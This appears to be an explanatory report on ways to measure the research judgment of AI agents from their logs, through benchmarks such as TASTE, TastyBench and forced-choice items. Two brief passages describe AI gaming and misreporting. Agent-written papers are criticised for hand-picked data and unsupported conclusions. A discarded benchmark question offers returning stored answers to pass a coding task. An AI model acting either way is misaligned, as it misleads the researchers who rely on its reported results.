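# Measuring the research judgment of AI agents from their work logs

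## What research judgment is and where it shows in an agent's log

Research judgment, which many papers call research taste, is skill at deciding what to try, when to stop and what a result shows. People have long tried to recognise it in colleagues and students, but measuring it in machines became a problem more recently, when language models began to work as research agents. These agents work on a research task for hours or days, running their own experiments, reading the results and choosing the next step without waiting for a person. Each run leaves a full record, called a log or trajectory, that contains much of the evidence about the agent's choices.

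Neel Nanda, whose series of posts on the craft of research began with *How I Think About My Research Process* (2025), gave a broad definition of taste that others have taken up. Nanda, a researcher in mechanistic interpretability (the study of what neural networks compute internally), defines taste as all the intuitions and judgments that guide a researcher's open-ended decisions, where there is no obvious way to find the right answer. Choosing a problem is the most visible case, but taste also includes telling an interesting anomaly from noise and sensing in advance that an experiment will be inconclusive. Nanda thinks taste is largely learned, and learned slowly, because feedback on a single experiment can arrive within minutes or days while feedback on the choice of a project can take months, a delay that also affects anyone trying to test taste.

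Tests have therefore measured only part of what the definition covers. *TastyBench* (Mahajan et al., 2025) borrows Nanda's wording but concentrates on selecting experiments. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) counts picking interesting problems as part of taste, but it gives every model a fixed problem and measures how well the model designs and interprets experiments.

Research judgment in an agent's run consists of five kinds of decision. The person who launched the agent usually chooses the problem. The agent then chooses a direction, an approach it may pursue over several experiments. It designs each experiment by deciding what to vary, what to hold constant, and how big a difference would count. It then interprets the result and decides whether to give up the direction or end the project. These decisions affect one another. In the runs that Jaffe and Sherburn reviewed, human experts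 typically made a single change per experiment, whereas Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, bundled several training runs into one experiment and so rarely abandoned an idea partway through.

Interest in measuring research judgment comes from the way AI companies now divide work between agents and people. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reported in September that OpenAI's agents produce more than three days of research output for every day its human researchers work. People still seem to decide where that effort goes. METR, an organisation that evaluates frontier AI models, assessed the agents inside four frontier labs in early 2026 and found no evidence that any of the labs relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions. *RTASTE* (Kanke, 2026) cites this finding and describes the step that labs have not delegated as close to taste. In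 September, humans at OpenAI still oversaw research priorities and the evaluation of results, according to Business Report's *OpenAI's AI agents are now outworking humans*. METR's finding doesn't show whether agents could make such decisions competently, because a lab might well withhold them from an agent that could. Forecasts of how fast AI could accelerate its own development depend on whether agents have that ability.

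### Judgment, implementation and luck

Implementation skill is the ability to carry out an experiment that somebody has already chosen, which includes writing the code, fixing the bugs and getting a trustworthy result. In *When AI builds itself* (2026), Anthropic uses this distinction to divide frontier model development into engineering and research. Engineering covers code, infrastructure and overseeing training, while research means deciding which experiments to run, interpreting the results and working out which ideas to try next. In mid-2026, Anthropic judged that Claude could already match or outperform skilled humans at executing a well-specified experiment, but that large gaps remained in its ability to choose goals.

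An agent can do competent engineering and still make weak research choices in the same run. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example. In the study, two agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 each received the central question of an unpublished conference paper, along with six days, $3,000 in model credits and further credits for GPUs, the chips that do the training. The agents debugged rented GPU machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete typeset papers, with human help only on matters such as a software bug, a deadline extension and a request for more readable prose. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' versions and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6, objecting to hand-picked data and to conclusions that the evidence did not support. The sample is only two papers,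 and the reviewers knew that an AI had written them and had their own answers to the questions. Newer models also do far better on tightly scored tasks, and Claude Opus 5.5 exceeded the best human attempts on TasteVal.

An agent's final score depends on its judgment, its execution and luck. Suppose one agent changes a model's architecture for a bad reason, but its score rises because it gets a favourable random seed (the number that fixes the chance elements of training). Another agent correctly suspects a problem with the training data, but a bug in its filter removes good documents along with the bad. Its score falls, and it drops the idea. Ranking the two by score would put the agent with worse judgment first.

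Kanke's study gives a rough sense of how much the coder can matter. Six models proposed 415 small experiments that started from recent language-processing papers, and separate agents, running on one of two models, implemented them. Three language models then audited the work and judged 18% of the experiments that Claude Opus 5.5 implemented to be unsound, meaning invalid or unfaithful to the proposal, against 3% of those that GPT-6.1 Sol implemented. The two coders mostly worked on different source papers, which may explain part of the gap. Even so, a proposer whose ideas went to the less reliable coder would have looked worse, whatever the quality of its ideas.

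Some evaluators give all the coding to one fixed agent, so that only the choices differ between models. Others examine the choices directly in the log. Both need a standard for scoring a choice, which may be the results it led to, the preference of experts or what the field did later.

### What the log holds

A research agent is a language model plus a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and memory and runs it in a loop. On each turn, the model reads what has happened so far and issues a message or a command. The scaffold executes any command and returns the output for the next turn. In Kirgis and colleagues' runs, the agent had a Linux machine and access to the open web, could delegate work to subagents (other copies of the model with their own instructions), and could check its remaining money, computing budget and time at any moment.

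The log of such a run is a long numbered list of steps. In Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)*, for example, a published specification for these logs, each step has a timestamp, a source (the system, the user or the agent) and a message. An agent's step may also contain the model's written reasoning, the tools it called with their exact arguments, their output, and the number and cost of the tokens (the word fragments that models read and write).

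The format's standard metrics count tokens and dollars, so an evaluator who wants to know how many GPU-hours an experiment used has to add that figure in the optional extra fields or work it out from timestamps and command output. Reasoning text is also optional. In Harbor's sample log, the agent gives its reasoning before it looks up a share price but not before it reports the answer. When the reasoning is missing, an evaluator can see what the agent did next but has to guess what it considered.

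### An invented run

The following run and its numbers are invented for illustration. An agent has to train a small language model to predict unseen text as well as possible, and it has 40 GPU-hours, enough for ten four-hour experiments. Its score is the validation loss, which measures prediction error on text held back from training, so lower is better. According to the task instructions, the validation losses of two runs of the same recipe typically differ by about 0.01 because of random seeds.

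| Experiment | GPU-hours used by its end | What the agent tries | Validation loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | Baseline, default settings | 3.50 |
| 2 | 8 | Learning-rate schedule: longer warm-up | 3.49 |
| 3 | 12 | Learning-rate schedule: different decay | 3.50 |
| 4 | 16 | Learning-rate schedule: lower peak | 3.49 |
| 5 | 20 | Learning-rate schedule: slower decay | 3.49 |
| 6 | 24 | Learning-rate schedule: shorter warm-up | 3.50 |
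| 7 | 28 | Learning-rate schedule: best settings combined | 3.49 |
| 8 | 32 | Training data: remove near-empty pages | 3.41 |
| 9 | 36 | Training data: also remove spam | 3.35 |
| 10 | 40 | Training data: stricter quality filter | 3.31 |

The learning-rate schedule controls how much the model's weights change at each stage of training. Six experiments on it improved the score by only 0.01, which is no larger than the noise, and the agent could have seen this by the end of experiment 4. The remaining 0.18 came from the three experiments on the training data. An agent that had turned to the data right after the baseline could have reached 3.31 by hour 16. If it had then found nothing better, the two runs would have finished with the same score.

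A run like this is plausible. TasteVal also allows 40 hours on a single GPU, and in one sample task the model may both select the training documents and adjust the learning rate. Jaffe and Sherburn report that older models, such as OpenAI's o1, typically resorted to sweeps over training settings after their first valid submission.

### Cutting the log into decision points

A decision point is a moment in a run when the agent could reasonably have done something different next. Most steps in a log, such as installing a package or fixing a crash, are part of carrying out a choice already made. The evaluator's first job is therefore to separate the decision points from the other steps.

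*Learning Scientific Exploration from Human Research Decision Trajectories* (Gong, Gu and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for extracting decisions from records of human research. It uses the commit history (the dated sequence of saved changes to a project's code) behind papers from NeurIPS, a large machine-learning conference. A language model goes through the commits in order and marks each one as irrelevant, as support for a decision already on its list, as a revision of one, as a new decision, as several at once, or as uncertain. It thus groups a changed component, an updated training script and a plot of the results into one decision, to study an alternative component. The pipeline rejects any decision that doesn't cite a code excerpt exactly matching the stored record.

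The procedure set aside 57% of the commits as irrelevant and yielded 13,271 decisions from 599 projects. At the end, 76.3% of the decisions were still in force, a later decision had replaced 12.1%, and the researchers had abandoned 11.5% without a clear successor. Researchers probably abandon a larger share of their decisions than this, because a quick trial that fails may never reach the repository.

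This procedure would probably find three decisions in the invented run: establish a baseline, adjust the schedule, and filter the data. These summarize the project fairly but are a poor basis for judging it, because experiments 3 to 7 would be counted only as support for the schedule decision or revisions of it. An evaluator would then miss the agent's choice at hour 16 to continue working on the schedule when it had good reason to stop. To catch such choices, an evaluator can place a decision point before every experiment, whether or not anything changed, which gives ten in this run. Where the agent can cancel a running experiment, as in TasteVal, an evaluator can also place one at each look at a training curve, because the agent could stop the experiment then.

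Another way to choose where to truncate a log is to use hindsight. Researchers at Anthropic went through real sessions in which a colleague worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. They looked for a moment where the colleague took a detour and kept only the work before it. This gave them 129 truncated records, and a model could propose its own next step from each one. Each truncation point mattered to the session, which is hard to guarantee when logs are cut mechanically. However, the researchers selected points where the human's choice could have been better, so the set cannot show how often ordinary decisions go wrong.

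An agent pivots when it abandons one direction for another. In the invented run, the agent pivots at hour 28, when it leaves the schedule for the data. Its move at hour 8 from a longer warm-up to a different decay is an adjustment within a direction. Telling the two apart takes some judgment, and where the line is drawn can change the results. Kirgis and colleagues saw their agents rerun experiments and add checks in response to criticism, so under a loose definition the agents would seem to pivot readily. Yet one agent rejected six approaches within its first fourteen hours, settled on a paper reporting a negative result, and never revised that plan, although 110 hours remained before its original deadline.

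### Choices that leave no trace

Some neglected options are easy to find because the agent wrote them down, so a reader can compare its plan with what it did. In the other run that Kirgis and colleagues studied, the agent planned to compare three methods over 36 to 48 hours. The first method gave some basic positive results, and the agent ended its exploration after five hours without trying the other two.

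An option that never occurred to the agent is harder to find, because no step in the log mentions it. Jaffe and Sherburn noticed one such omission only because they had human runs of the same tasks. The strongest experts measured the spread between repeated runs in their first experiment and later discarded any single-run improvement smaller than that spread. Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment with a different seed. Each experiment in its logs looks reasonable by itself, and no step records a decision against repeating one.

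Suppose that in the invented run, the agent's reasoning at hour 16 compares a slower decay with a shorter warm-up and doesn't mention the training data, which first comes up after experiment 7. Someone who reads only that step finds a sensible comparison between two small changes. The better option has to come from outside the log, for instance from another run of the same task or from an expert. Kanke used an easier source for a related purpose. To find out which proposals were obvious, Kanke showed six models each source paper and had each model list ten follow-up experiments. A similar list for hour 16 might well include the training data. It would not reveal ideas that both the agent and the models miss, and models tend to propose similar ideas. For one of Kanke's papers, all four of the larger models, working alone and in teams, listed the same experiment first.

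## Deciding what counts as a good choice

At hour 16 of the invented run, the agent went on to another learning-rate experiment. That may or may not have been a mistake, depending on whether we judge the choice by its result, by what experts prefer, or by how the field later developed.

### Results, and good bets that lose

The most direct way to judge a choice is by its result. In the invented run, filtering the data helped far more than adjusting the schedule, but the evaluator can compare the two only because the agent eventually tried both. A log normally has no results for the options the agent passed over, so the evaluator has to run those separately.

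Even without bugs or lucky seeds, a result can mislead an evaluator about whether an agent chose well, because the agent has to choose before it knows the outcome. Suppose an agent has time for one more experiment. Based on the evidence so far, a new data filter has a 40% chance of lowering the loss by 0.10, and a small learning-rate change has a 90% chance of lowering it by 0.02. Otherwise, each does nothing. The expected improvement is the chance of success times the gain, which is 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.04 for the filter and 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.018 for the learning-rate change, so the filter is the better choice. But if an evaluator runs each experiment once and compares the results, the filter will rank below the learning-rate change whenever the filter fails and the learning-rate change works, which happens 0.6 × 0.9 = 54% of the time.

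This problem mostly goes away over repeated choices. Over ten independent choices with these odds and additive gains, always taking the filter would beat always taking the learning-rate change about 91% of the time. Expected improvement is also not always the right thing to maximise. An agent that needs only another 0.01 to reach a required score should change the learning rate, which achieves this 90% of the time, compared with 40% for the filter.

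A decision is good if it was the best bet on the evidence that the agent had, or could easily have got, at the time, whether or not it turned out well. To score a single decision, an evaluator needs to know how likely each option was to succeed, which the log doesn't show. The evaluator can estimate this by running each option several times or by asking people who know the field. Those people should not know how the run ended, since hindsight makes a result look more predictable than it was.

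### Expert preference

Experts can judge an untried option in minutes, and they also know about similar attempts that failed and were never published. Their main drawback as a standard is that they disagree with each other. TASTE, a benchmark of AI safety proposals from Anthropic, therefore focuses on cases where experienced researchers agree. But experts who agree can still be wrong, particularly about work that exists only as a proposal.

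Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025), in *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, tested whether experts' opinions of untried research ideas held up after researchers carried them out. The ideas were new ways of prompting language models. Human researchers had written 19 of them and an agent built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet had written 24, and expert reviewers had scored them all in an earlier study. Each of 43 researchers received one idea at random from their preferred topics, spent about 100 hours on it and wrote a short paper. A new panel of 58 reviewers, who did not know where the ideas came from, then scored the finished projects. The average scores, out of 10, were as follows.

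| | Human ideas, before | Human ideas, after | Model's ideas, before | Model's ideas, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

On every scale, the model's ideas scored higher than the human ideas at first but lower by the end. Their scores fell significantly more than those of the human ideas, but the final human lead is not statistically significant when each project counts once. The study therefore shows that the model's advantage disappeared, but not whether its ideas were worse.

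Part of the explanation is that reviewers of a bare proposal often assumed the method would work, while reviewers of a finished project could see that it had barely beaten a simple baseline or that the comparison with earlier work was missing. Six of the model's ideas also promised evaluations by human participants, which the researchers replaced with automatic grading to save time and money. Leaving those six out did not change the conclusion. Scores before and after the work were weakly correlated in most cases, and for excitement about the model's ideas the correlation was moderately negative.

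The scores after execution are also expert opinions, so the study compares what experts think without results to what they think with them. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is several generations old, so the size of its drop is weak evidence about current models. The finding about reviewers should stay relevant longer than the finding about the model, but it may apply less to decisions in the middle of a run, where an expert already has several results. At hour 16 of the invented run, for example, an expert would have seen three schedule experiments produce no gain larger than the noise.

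### What the field did later

An evaluator can also let the research community decide, by giving a model only the evidence available before some date and checking its choices against what happened afterwards. *Proof of Time* checks them against later citations, peer-review awards, shifts in researchers' agendas and progress on benchmarks. *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) uses where papers appeared and how prestigious the venue was. Citations are the most common measure, because they are public and there are millions of them.

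*TastyBench* judges research ideas by citation velocity, the rate at which a paper gathers citations. It started with 200 papers from early 2024 on reinforcement learning for language models, kept the 38 that proposed algorithmic improvements for mathematics, coding and reasoning, and ranked them by citations per month over their first 15 months. A language model condensed each abstract to its core idea, without results. Other models then compared the ideas in pairs, and *TastyBench* turned their choices into rankings with the Elo system, used to rate chess players. Each model's score is the correlation between its ranking and the citation ranking. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT 5.1, the leading models of late 2025, did about equally badly, even when the prompt named citation velocity as the only goal. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 0.525 after reading each paper's full introduction and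 methods, which often discuss the results.

*AI Can Learn Scientific Taste* (Tong, Li and colleagues, 2026) trains a model by rewarding it for picking the more cited of two papers, given their titles, abstracts and dates. The training set had 720,341 pairs, each matched by field and period and with a significant difference in citations. On 1,000 test pairs, training raised the 30-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 69.7% to 82.7%, compared with 81.6% for GPT-5.4 Thinking without this training. An answer counts as correct only if the model picks the more cited paper whichever one is listed first, so random guessing would score 25%. The trained model scored 83.1% on papers from 2025, after the training data ended.

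The two studies conflict less than they appear to. Tong and colleagues drew their pairs from computer science, mathematics, physics and other fields, and kept only pairs with a clear gap in citations. The TastyBench papers came from one narrow topic, all had at least 20 citations, and many must have been close together in the ranking. The studies also gave models different information. An abstract usually describes how well the method worked, so a model that reads abstracts is partly judging outcomes, whereas a researcher choosing a project has only the idea.

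#### Citations and visibility

Researchers cite what they have seen, and they are more likely to see work by famous groups or well-connected authors, or on fashionable topics. TastyBench raises the concern that its measure might reflect authors' prestige or access to computing power more than the quality of the idea. It also has no human baseline, so nobody knows whether good researchers would do well on the test.

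Tong and colleagues tried to remove the effect of popular names and topics. One control used 541 pairs of papers, with both papers in each pair linked to the same faculty member and matched by subfield and publication quarter. Another used 245 pairs matched closely by topic. Training still improved accuracy by 8 to 12 percentage points in both, so the model had learned more than which names and topics are popular. They acknowledge that the controls cannot remove every bias and that some important papers collect few citations at first.

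Other results in the same paper fit the visibility objection fairly well. The citation-trained model also predicted which papers got more online attention, with 86.3% accuracy. Tong and colleagues take this as a sign that its judgment generalises, but a model that had learned what gets noticed would also predict attention well. In the paper's sample answer, the model correctly picks a paper on an optimisation algorithm, and its reasons include the topic's relevance and "citation momentum". These are sensible grounds for predicting citations, but they don't establish whether the method was a good idea.

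#### Matching a model's own proposals

An evaluator can have a model propose research, rather than rank existing papers, and check whether the field went on to do something similar. *IdeaTaste* (Zhong, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did this for four areas of AI: machine learning systems, code generation, world models (learned simulations of an environment) and automated research. Agents running on six models searched literature published by the end of 2025 and wrote more than 90,000 proposals. The researchers measured the overlap in cited literature between these proposals and 11,566 papers from January to August 2026. They also had a model judge compare short summaries of each idea, covering its type of contribution, problem, motivation, approach and research plan.

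Human papers rarely share ideas, so the human baseline was how similar the 2026 papers were to one another. The agents reached about 26% of that baseline on citations and 18% on ideas. They found the field's problems far more often than its solutions. For example, one 2026 paper reduced the overhead of loading parts of a model into memory by retraining the component that selects the parts, so that it would reuse recent ones. A proposal from Qwen3.8-27B addressed the same problem by predicting which parts would be needed and loading them in advance. The model judge counted this approach as a miss, although it may be a good one.

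Zhong and colleagues say that their benchmark measures whether agents anticipate what a community chooses, and that neither a close match nor a poor one shows whether an idea is good. Llama 4 Scout matched the most human ideas of any model, yet expert reviewers gave its proposals an average of 22.5 out of 100, against 36 to 47 for the other models and 49 for the 2026 papers. DeepSeek-V4-Flash had some of the lowest idea-matching scores but the best ratings of the six models.

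To find out whether unmatched proposals were overlooked opportunities, eleven reviewers assessed 192 documents without being told their source. They rated the expected success of unmatched proposals at 47 out of 100, against 54 for proposals with a human counterpart and about 70 for the 2026 papers. This suggests that the unmatched proposals were somewhat weaker on average, but the reviewers labelled 86% of the agents' proposals as AI-written, so the blinding worked poorly. The comparison with the 2026 papers also puts the agents at a disadvantage, because researchers writing in mid-2026 could read papers from earlier that year. None of the six models was among the strongest available.

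*HindSight* (Jiang, 2026) scores a research proposal by the citations and venue of the best later paper that resembles it, so a proposal that resembles no later paper scores zero. Jiang recognises that this favours conformity and penalises ideas the field has not reached yet. Jiang compared 100 ideas from a system that searched the literature with 100 from the same model without search. The system with search scored 0.297 against 0.119, while a model judge rated the two sets almost equally, at 7.44 and 7.40 out of 10. However, the model may have seen papers it was supposed to predict, because the test's cutoff was June 2023 and the model's training data ran to December 2023. One of the best matches was IP-Adapter, an image-generation paper from August 2023.

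#### Limiting the test to what was foreseeable

Even with a clean cutoff, luck affects the score, because some developments were impossible to foresee. *ForeSci* (Tian, Yin and colleagues, 2026) tries to exclude these. In its 500 tasks, a model has to pick the direction most likely to gain momentum, identify a bottleneck and what solving it would open up, rank research options for a team, or choose a venue for a project. Each task is based on trends and limitations visible in papers from before the cutoff, which for most tasks was September 30, 2025. Human experts checked that the earlier evidence supported the answer, and many tasks accept several answers. This comes closer to scoring the decision itself, though the people who judged what was foreseeable already knew what had happened.

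Tian and colleagues scored agreement with later developments separately from persuasiveness, which they estimated with a predictor trained on human ratings of 1,200 answers. For GPT-5.2, adding an agent system that searched the earlier literature raised persuasiveness from 0.688 to 0.748 but agreement only from 0.619 to 0.640. In one planning task, an agent running on Qwen3-235B supported its answer well from the literature but ranked the evaluation of embodied AI (systems that act in a physical environment) last because the tools were immature. The answer key ranked it first on the grounds that the same gap was the most urgent problem to solve. Before the outcome was known, an expert might have accepted either argument.

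These tests are better for judging the choice of a project than the choices an agent makes during a run. Published papers mostly describe work that succeeded, as TastyBench notes, so they provide little evidence about when to stop. A later paper is also unlikely to settle whether the agent at hour 16 should have run a fifth experiment or examined the data.

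## Asking a model to choose between two directions

An evaluator can describe the run up to hour 16 to a model and ask whether to try another learning-rate experiment or a cleaner dataset next. This kind of question, which makes the model pick one of two research directions, is called a forced-choice item. The model can answer without running any experiments, so the test costs far less than a research run. Most of the work is in writing fair questions and finding out which answer is right.

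### Writing the question

The evaluator first tells the model the task, the 24 GPU-hours that remain at hour 16, the four results so far and the 0.01 spread between repeated runs. The description should give the results without interpreting them. Saying that the schedule experiments have stalled would give the model the conclusion that the agent failed to draw.

The evaluator then pairs the better direction with a plausible alternative, called a distractor. A slower learning-rate decay works well here because the agent chose it. A hundredfold increase in the learning rate would be a poor distractor because any model that knows the basics of training would reject it.

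The wording of the options can also reveal the answer. A model could choose "fix the neglected training data" over "keep adjusting the schedule" without reading the log. "Train on a copy of the data without near-empty pages" and "train with a slower learning-rate decay" are a fairer pair, since they are equally specific and neither hints at a result.

Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *The Tasteful Agent*, gave rules like these to GPT-5.6 Sol, which drafted questions from agent logs for their benchmark, Taste-Bench. The model had to phrase both options in parallel, avoid words such as "properly" and "mistakenly", and reject any question whose losing option no competent engineer would propose. Four other models then answered each question without seeing the task or the log, and Pan and colleagues discarded it if all four were right. Only 729 of 1,809 questions remained, even though the drafts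 had already met these rules. One discarded question was about a task to write a program that solves as many coding problems as possible, and one of its options was to return stored answers to three problems and nothing for the rest. The filter is lenient, because it keeps questions that three of the four models guessed correctly.

### Showing both orders

Models often favour an option because of its position. Trehan and Chopra (2026), in *Eliciting Research Taste in LLMs through Future Research Direction Choice*, saw this in a pilot with three options per question. When they moved the intended answer from first place to last, the rate at which Claude Opus 4.5 chose it rose from 43% to 71%, and the rate for Qwen3 Max rose from 26% to 69%. They then switched to two options and asked every question twice, once in each order.

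An evaluator can average a model's accuracy over the two orders, or count an answer as correct only if the model is right in both. Tong and colleagues used the stricter rule in their citation test, and *The Tasteful Agent* and *Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) use it too. To see the difference, suppose that three models without any judgment each answer 100 questions in both orders. One guesses, one always answers A, and one has firm preferences that are right half the time.

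| | Right in both orders | Wrong in both orders | Answer changes with the order | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guesses at random | 25 | 25 | 50 | 50% |
| Always answers A | 0 | 0 | 100 | 50% |
| Firm but arbitrary preferences | 50 | 50 | 0 | 50% |

All three have the same average score. The strict rule separates them, but it gives the model with arbitrary preferences twice the guesser's score, even though that model's choices are no better. Evaluators should therefore report all four columns.

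Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found that models do behave like the one that always answers A. They gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values and asked for single-letter answers. Claude Opus 4.8, used through a command-line client, mostly gave the same letter in both orders on 11 of the 18 (61%). Averaged over the two orders, those answers look like a balanced opinion. With reasoning switched on, the share of such dilemmas fell to 22%. Research questions may produce less of this bias, since evaluators usually let the model reason first, but anyone who has run both orders can check for it without running the model again.

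*What Proves You Wrong* (2026), a benchmark of research ideas, lists the pairs whose verdict depends on which idea comes first. It treats them as a result in their own right because the judge cannot resolve those comparisons. It counts each pair as one observation, since counting the two orders separately would make the sample look twice as large as it is.

### Expert preferences as the answer key

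TASTE, the benchmark of AI safety proposals mentioned earlier, takes its answers from researchers. To build it, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) started with 93 proposals that researchers had pitched to the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked back from each proposal to a question that might have prompted it, then wrote new proposals in reply to such questions. After several rounds of filtering, mostly by the same model, 45 questions remained, each with three short proposals. Because a language model had already judged these proposals good, other models may find it harder to tell them apart.

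Ten AI safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the proposals. Four of them scored each set from 1 (a typical language model's idea) to 5 (worthy of an experienced full-time researcher) and stated how confident they were. They then met in pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

The first round of scores would have made a poor answer key, because two researchers who scored the same pair of proposals for a question preferred the same one only 53% of the time. Discussion improved agreement with researchers outside the discussion only when the researcher ended up strongly confident. Agreement rose from 59% to 68% in those cases, but fell from 56% to 46% at weak confidence and from 49% to 42% at medium confidence. Averaging the two partners' original scores gave 57%, so the discussion added something that averaging did not. In 17% of disagreements,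 one researcher had misread the proposal, which was easy to fix. In another 23%, the researchers had different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would generalise.

Baig and colleagues kept only pairs in which one strongly confident researcher had scored the two proposals at least two points apart, and they used no proposal in more than ten pairs. This left 92 pairs in the final benchmark. The ratings took about 90 hours of researchers' time.

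#### Why a perfect score is out of reach

The answer to each TASTE question is one researcher's opinion, so even a good judge will disagree with some of the answers. To estimate how often, Baig and colleagues compared each answer with the scores of researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the person who set it. The scores agreed with the answer in 77% of the 85 pairs where they did not tie, so a model that judged as well as these researchers should score about 77%.

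A judge better than the individual researchers could score above their 77% agreement rate. Suppose one proposal in each pair is better and every researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens with probability *p*² + (1 − *p*)². Setting this to 0.77 gives *p* ≈ 0.87, so a judge who always picked the better proposal would match the answer key 87% of the time. If the confident researchers who set the answers were more reliable than the others, the figure would be higher. A judge as good as the raters should therefore score about 77%, and the highest achievable score is somewhere between that and 100%.

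The 77% is uncertain. Baig and colleagues had to drop some pairs to meet the ten-pair cap, and choosing those pairs at random gives results from 70% to 82%. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, they found 83% agreement. One researcher set 38 of the 92 answers, so a model could raise its score a good deal by learning that person's tastes.

#### How the models did

Claude Fable 5, a predecessor of the Fable 5.1 model discussed earlier, scored 60%, the highest of 19 models. The others scored between 41% and 59%. With only 92 pairs, the margin of error is about ten points either way, so few of these differences are meaningful. Four proposals appear in ten pairs each. Without them, 52 pairs remain, on which human agreement is about 70% and Fable 5 scores 62%. The gap between the model and the researchers shrinks from 17 points to 8, so a large part of the gap depends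 on those four proposals.

Some of the models' errors had little to do with research judgment. Reversing the order of two proposals moved the models' stated probabilities by up to 25 percentage points. The models also gave too much weight to the question that prompted each proposal, although the rating instructions, which they received too, were to ignore how well a proposal answered it. With the questions shown, Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals came from different questions and 31% on the 18 pairs whose proposals shared a question. Its score on those 18 pairs rose to 47% when the evaluators hid the question. These are small samples, but five leading models gained 17 points on average from the same change.

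A fair criticism of TASTE is that neither the researchers nor the models had enough to work with. The researchers spent about ten minutes on each proposal, including discussion. The models had only the text they were given and could not search the literature, although they were instructed to penalise ideas that had already been published. The models also had nobody to discuss the proposals with, and the researchers agreed with each other more than chance only after discussion.

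A reasoning model may be able to weigh both sides by itself if it has a large enough budget. Fable 5 rose from 48% at low reasoning effort to 60% at the maximum, but no other model improved consistently with more effort. Baig and colleagues did not test models with search or in discussion with one another, so Fable 5 may be capable of more than 60%. Time seems to matter for people too. In a related round of ratings without discussion, agreement stayed near 50%, and Baig and colleagues concluded that the reviewers had needed longer.

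### The authors' next step as the answer key

An evaluator who cannot spend 90 hours on ratings can take the answers from published papers. Trehan and Chopra used 19 machine-learning papers from December 2025 to February 2026. For each question, a model reads a paper's goal, tested hypotheses and main results, then chooses what the project should do next. One option is a next step recommended in the paper. The other is a distractor from the future-work section of a similar paper. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rewrote all the options in the same style and checked that each distractor was plausible and different from the paper's own suggestions. Trehan and Chopra gave the resulting 80 pairs to eight models, with the options in both orders.

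| Model | Author's option in both orders | Distractor in both orders | Choice changes with the order | Author's option, average of the two orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 67.5% | 15.0% | 17.5% | 76% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 23.8% | 13.8% | 69% |
| GPT-5.2 Pro | 57.5% | 30.0% | 12.5% | 64% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 55.0% | 26.2% | 18.8% | 64% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 50.0% | 21.2% | 28.7% | 64% |
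| Qwen3 Max | 50.0% | 23.8% | 26.2% | 63% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 50.0% | 36.2% | 13.8% | 57% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 45.0% | 35.0% | 20.0% | 55% |

Trehan and Chopra call the first column author alignment and the second stable divergence. The last column follows from the others, because a model whose choice depends on the order picks the author's option in one of the two orders. This column can be roughly compared with their human pilot, in which ten people each saw only one order. When participants did not decline to answer, they picked the author's option 58 of 95 times (61%), which is within the models' range. They answered only 23 of the 80 questions, and most had no degree above a bachelor's, so the pilot does not show how often experts would pick the author's option.

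The distractors are also weak because, in 64 of the 80 pairs, a standard automatic similarity measure puts the author's option closer in wording or meaning to the project description. A rule that always picked the closer option would score 80%, higher than any of the models. The models do not seem to have relied on this cue, since 77% of their stable divergences went against it, but a model trained on questions of this kind could learn to use it and appear to have excellent judgment.

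#### Whether the authors are right

A paper's future-work section may not contain the best next experiment. Authors may use the section to answer an expected criticism or to list work they don't plan to do, and they may keep their best idea to themselves. The distractors are recommendations by other researchers working on similar problems. Trehan and Chopra accept that a distractor may be the better direction, so they use the term "alignment with the author" instead of "accuracy".

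The results give some reason to doubt the answer key. At least four of the eight models consistently preferred the distractor on 24 of the 80 pairs. The human participants mostly preferred the distractor on 8 of their 23 questions and the author's option on 12, and they tied on 3. Agreement among models is weak evidence because models tend to share preferences, but the human answers show that people can reasonably disagree with the authors too.

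In one example, a scientific assistant made up of several agents sent 90% of requests to the right agent. The authors recommended a better system for coordinating the agents and connecting them to scientific computers. Claude Opus 4.5 preferred to make the agents more reliable over long tasks, with the good argument that 90% accuracy at each step leaves only about a 35% chance of getting through ten steps. When Trehan and Chopra asked the same model to predict what the authors would choose, it switched to the authors' option. A model that scores well on this test may therefore be good at guessing what authors write, which is a different skill from choosing well. Most divergences stayed the same when the question changed, though (114 of 157), and only 11 switched fully to the authors' side.

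### Answers from experiments

Foster, Al Omari and colleagues (2026), in *AI Research Preference Models*, took their answers from experiments that agents had already run. They used AIRA-dojo, a scaffold in which an agent repeatedly modifies its best program so far and runs the result. Writing a new version takes much less compute than training a model with it, so the agent can propose many more versions than it can test. A research preference model chooses which one to run.

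Despite the name, Foster and colleagues used existing language models with their weights unchanged. An automatic procedure improved the prompt, which raised GPT-5's accuracy on development questions from 57.7% to 59.0%. For each comparison, the model is given the task, the plan and code of both candidates, and earlier programs from the same run with their scores. It has to pick the candidate more likely to lead to the best result after further changes.

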